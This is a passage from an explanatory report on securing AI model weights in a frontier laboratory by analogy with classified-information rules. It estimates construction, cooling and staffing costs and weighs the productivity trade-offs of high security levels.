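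The government has separate rules for classified computer systems and networks. Section 2001.50 refers agencies to other national policies for these. A classified network, like an AI cluster, is always on, serves many people and can leak a lot of information quickly, but agencies still need to lock up their servers. A laboratory that copied only the containers, alarms and response times would be missing the rules that protect information on computers and networks.

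The system has a worse record against insiders, as the leaks by Manning, Snowden and Teixeira showed. To do better, a laboratory would have to limit what authorized people can copy, which is the purpose of enclaves and output caps. These measures have not been used much, at least at the scale of a frontier laboratory.

### Cost and scale

A single drive costs little to protect, but a cluster is expensive and needs far more cooling than SCIF builders normally provide. For example, Adamo Security sells a 20-foot shipping container, built to ICD 705 standards, that holds up to four server racks. Its five tons of cooling remove about 17.6 kW of heat. One AI rack at 100 kW would need the cooling of almost six such containers. A cluster of 1,000 of these racks would use 100 megawatts and need the cooling of about 5,700 containers.

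Nobody would build a cluster that way, and a single large hall has some advantages. Suppose it has the same floor space per rack as the container, about 40 square feet. A thousand racks then need 40,000 square feet, or a square hall 200 feet on each side. This is a low estimate, since it leaves out the rooms for power and cooling equipment. With walls 20 feet high, compare the surface that the builder has to make resistant to entry:

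| | Four-rack container | Hall for 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 160 square feet | 40,000 square feet |
| Walls, floor and roof | About 800 square feet | 96,000 square feet |
| Protected surface per rack | About 200 square feet | 96 square feet |

The large hall needs less than half as much protected surface for each rack, so if the cost per square foot were the same, security construction would cost less per rack as the cluster grew. Openings in the walls add to the cost, though. All 100 megawatts have to come in through the walls as electricity and go out as heat, and the SL5 draft requires every such opening to be as secure as the wall around it. Shielding against radio signals makes each opening more expensive. The total could be large, but it would probably be a small share of what the accelerators inside cost.

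Staffing is a continuing expense. Keeping two authorized employees in the hall at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or between eight and nine full-time jobs. If technicians are also repairing machines in five places at all hours, escorting them takes another 21. At an illustrative cost of $200,000 per person, the 29 or so employees would cost about $6 million a year. That is small compared with the reported cost of training GPT-4, and would be even smaller compared with that of a more recent model.

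The largest drawback is probably slower work. Researchers who have to submit code for testing before it can run near the weights will try fewer ideas in a day, which matters to a laboratory worried about its competitors. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those its experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts differed widely over how much such measures would cost and how much they would help.

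A laboratory can reduce this burden by protecting fewer things. The SL5 draft already keeps less capable models outside the enclaves, where researchers can work with them more freely. The laboratory can apply the full protections to the offline copies and the keys immediately, since hardly anyone needs them day to day.
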